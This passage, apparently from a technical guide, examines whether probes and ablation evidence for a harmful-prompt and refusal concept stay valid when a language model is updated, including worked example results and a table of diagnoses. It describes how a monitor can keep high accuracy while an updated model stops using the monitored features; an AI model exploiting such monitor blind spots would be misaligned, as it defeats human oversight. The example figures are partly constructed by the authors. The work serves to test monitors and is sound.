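| Frozen, on B | 0.896 | 3.4% | 48% | 29% |
| Realigned, on B | 0.944 | 1.7% | 55% | 47% |
| Retrained, on B | 0.952 | none to test | none to test | 51% |

The frozen probe fails on both AUC and false positives. Resetting its threshold fixes the false positives, but the probe then catches only 29% of harmful prompts. The retrained probe shows that B still encodes the distinction, and realignment recovers most of it without new labels. The 90% interval for the realigned probe's change in AUC runs from −0.011 to −0.001. The interval excludes zero, so the probe is slightly worse, but it passes because the whole interval lies within the margin of 0.02.

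With its new threshold, the realigned probe flags 12% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, up from 11% on A, and 72% of requests for weapons instructions, down from 74%. Both changes are within 5 points, but the developer should also check their intervals.

To run the ablation, the developer computes the mean difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts for each version, then removes the part of every activation that lies along that direction. On 500 harmful prompts, A's refusal rate falls 55 points, from 90% to 35%, and B's falls 48 points, from 92% to 44%. Removing random directions changes either rate by at most 2 points, so both models clearly use the direction.

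To check whether the 7-point difference between the two drops matters, the developer repeats the update with three other seeds and gets drops of 46, 51 and 53 points. The drops of the four updated models differ by up to 7 points, and A's drop is 2 points from the nearest of them, so these runs give no evidence that the training recipe weakens the effect. But the developer can't declare the effect unchanged either, because the 90% interval for the difference between A and the released B runs from 3.3 to 10.7 points, which crosses the margin of 10. If the true difference is 7 points and s is 0.5, the developer needs about 1,700 prompts for an 80% chance of passing, according to Singh's formula.

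The developer can use the realigned probe with its new threshold, but should leave the ablation result marked as undecided. The mapping is only for monitoring, so the developer skips the steering test.

Most of these steps have published precedents. The comparison of frozen, realigned and retrained probes follows Duan, the threshold reset follows Shire and Kim, the rerun band follows Chen and colleagues, and the equivalence tests follow Singh. The weapons check, the comparison of ablations across versions and these margins were put together for this example. The procedure as a whole is untested.

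### Four diagnoses

Different combinations of results point to different problems, and each needs its own remedy.

| Diagnosis | Frozen probe's AUC | Retrained probe's AUC | Effect of ablation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | Reset the threshold |
| Moved | lower | as before | unchanged along the new direction | Realign or retrain |
| Lost | lower | much lower | little or none | Look in other layers, then remap or retire the concept |
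| Readable but no longer used | high or low | high | little or none | Keep for reading only, and test against behaviour |

Version B in the example had both moved and become miscalibrated. To separate the two, Varshney recommends plotting each prompt's new score against its old one. The points lie on a line with a slope of 1 if every score has moved by the same amount, and scatter if the signal has weakened. In constructed data, resetting the threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17% to 37% of the accuracy lost to a weakened signal.

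The hardest diagnosis to establish is that a concept has been lost, because the concept may survive non-linearly or in another layer. If a retrained probe still does fairly well, it has to be compared with the text-only baseline described earlier.

Barez and colleagues point out that a concept can remain readable after the model has stopped using it, because later layers may ignore information that a probe can decode. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports an example in a vision model trained to count objects. In the final layers, probes on the image patches containing the objects recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those patches' activations no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, the same patches affected the answer although the count was hard to read from them.

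In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), removing features that contributed only to a probe's score changed none of a small Llama model's top predictions. Removing features that contributed only to the model's output changed all of them and left the probe's score almost the same. The researchers selected the two sets for this contrast, so the result shows that a feature can contribute to one without the other, but not how often this happens. A probe's weights also don't reveal which features affect the model's behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing the features most aligned with a truth probe changed behaviour only about a third as often as removing features chosen partly by how active they were.

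These examples compare parts of one model. An update could produce the same split over time if it rerouted a decision through other features and left the old ones in place. A monitor on the old features would keep its high AUC, but its readings would no longer be much help in predicting what the model would do.

### Does earlier evidence count?

On the strict view, every new version needs its own validation. Bal argues that the causal link between a feature and a concept is specific to one trained checkpoint, and recommends repeating the causal tests whenever the SAE is retrained. Most of the exact counts changed when Bal repeated the toy experiment, which supports this view.

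The opposing view is that updates usually preserve enough for old evidence to remain useful. Tsatsos calls this the preserved-representation assumption, meaning that the updated model keeps the concept in a form close enough to the original for the old classifier to work. His results and Duan's show that the assumption often holds for reading the concept, at least once the probe has been refitted. There is much less evidence on whether ablation and steering effects survive.

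*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) offers a way to decide, case by case, whether evidence from one study supports a claim about another setting. It does so only if the system, the kinds of input, the conditions of use, the outcome measured and the period all match, or if separate evidence covers any difference. An unchanged product name isn't enough. When a probe is applied to an 8-bit copy of the same model, only the system has changed, and Duan's quantisation tests partly cover that difference for AUC. When it is applied to a new release with a different system prompt and new users, at least three of the five conditions have changed.

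Evidence can fail to carry over even when all five seem to match, if an average hides something that affects the result. For example, Duan's refusal probes lost far less AUC than the personal-data probes, so an average over both would describe neither well.

The strict view is more convincing for the reading tests, mainly because they take so little work. Once a developer has stored labelled prompts, rerunning the first three tests takes one pass through the new model. Reynolds calls this replacement, because a direct result on the new version replaces an argument from the old one. Causal tests take more work, and repeating an update several times to measure noise may be impractical for a large model. In those cases, a developer can reasonably rely on earlier results for a while, provided they decide in advance which changes will trigger a new test, such as further training, a new SAE or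 a different use for the mapping.
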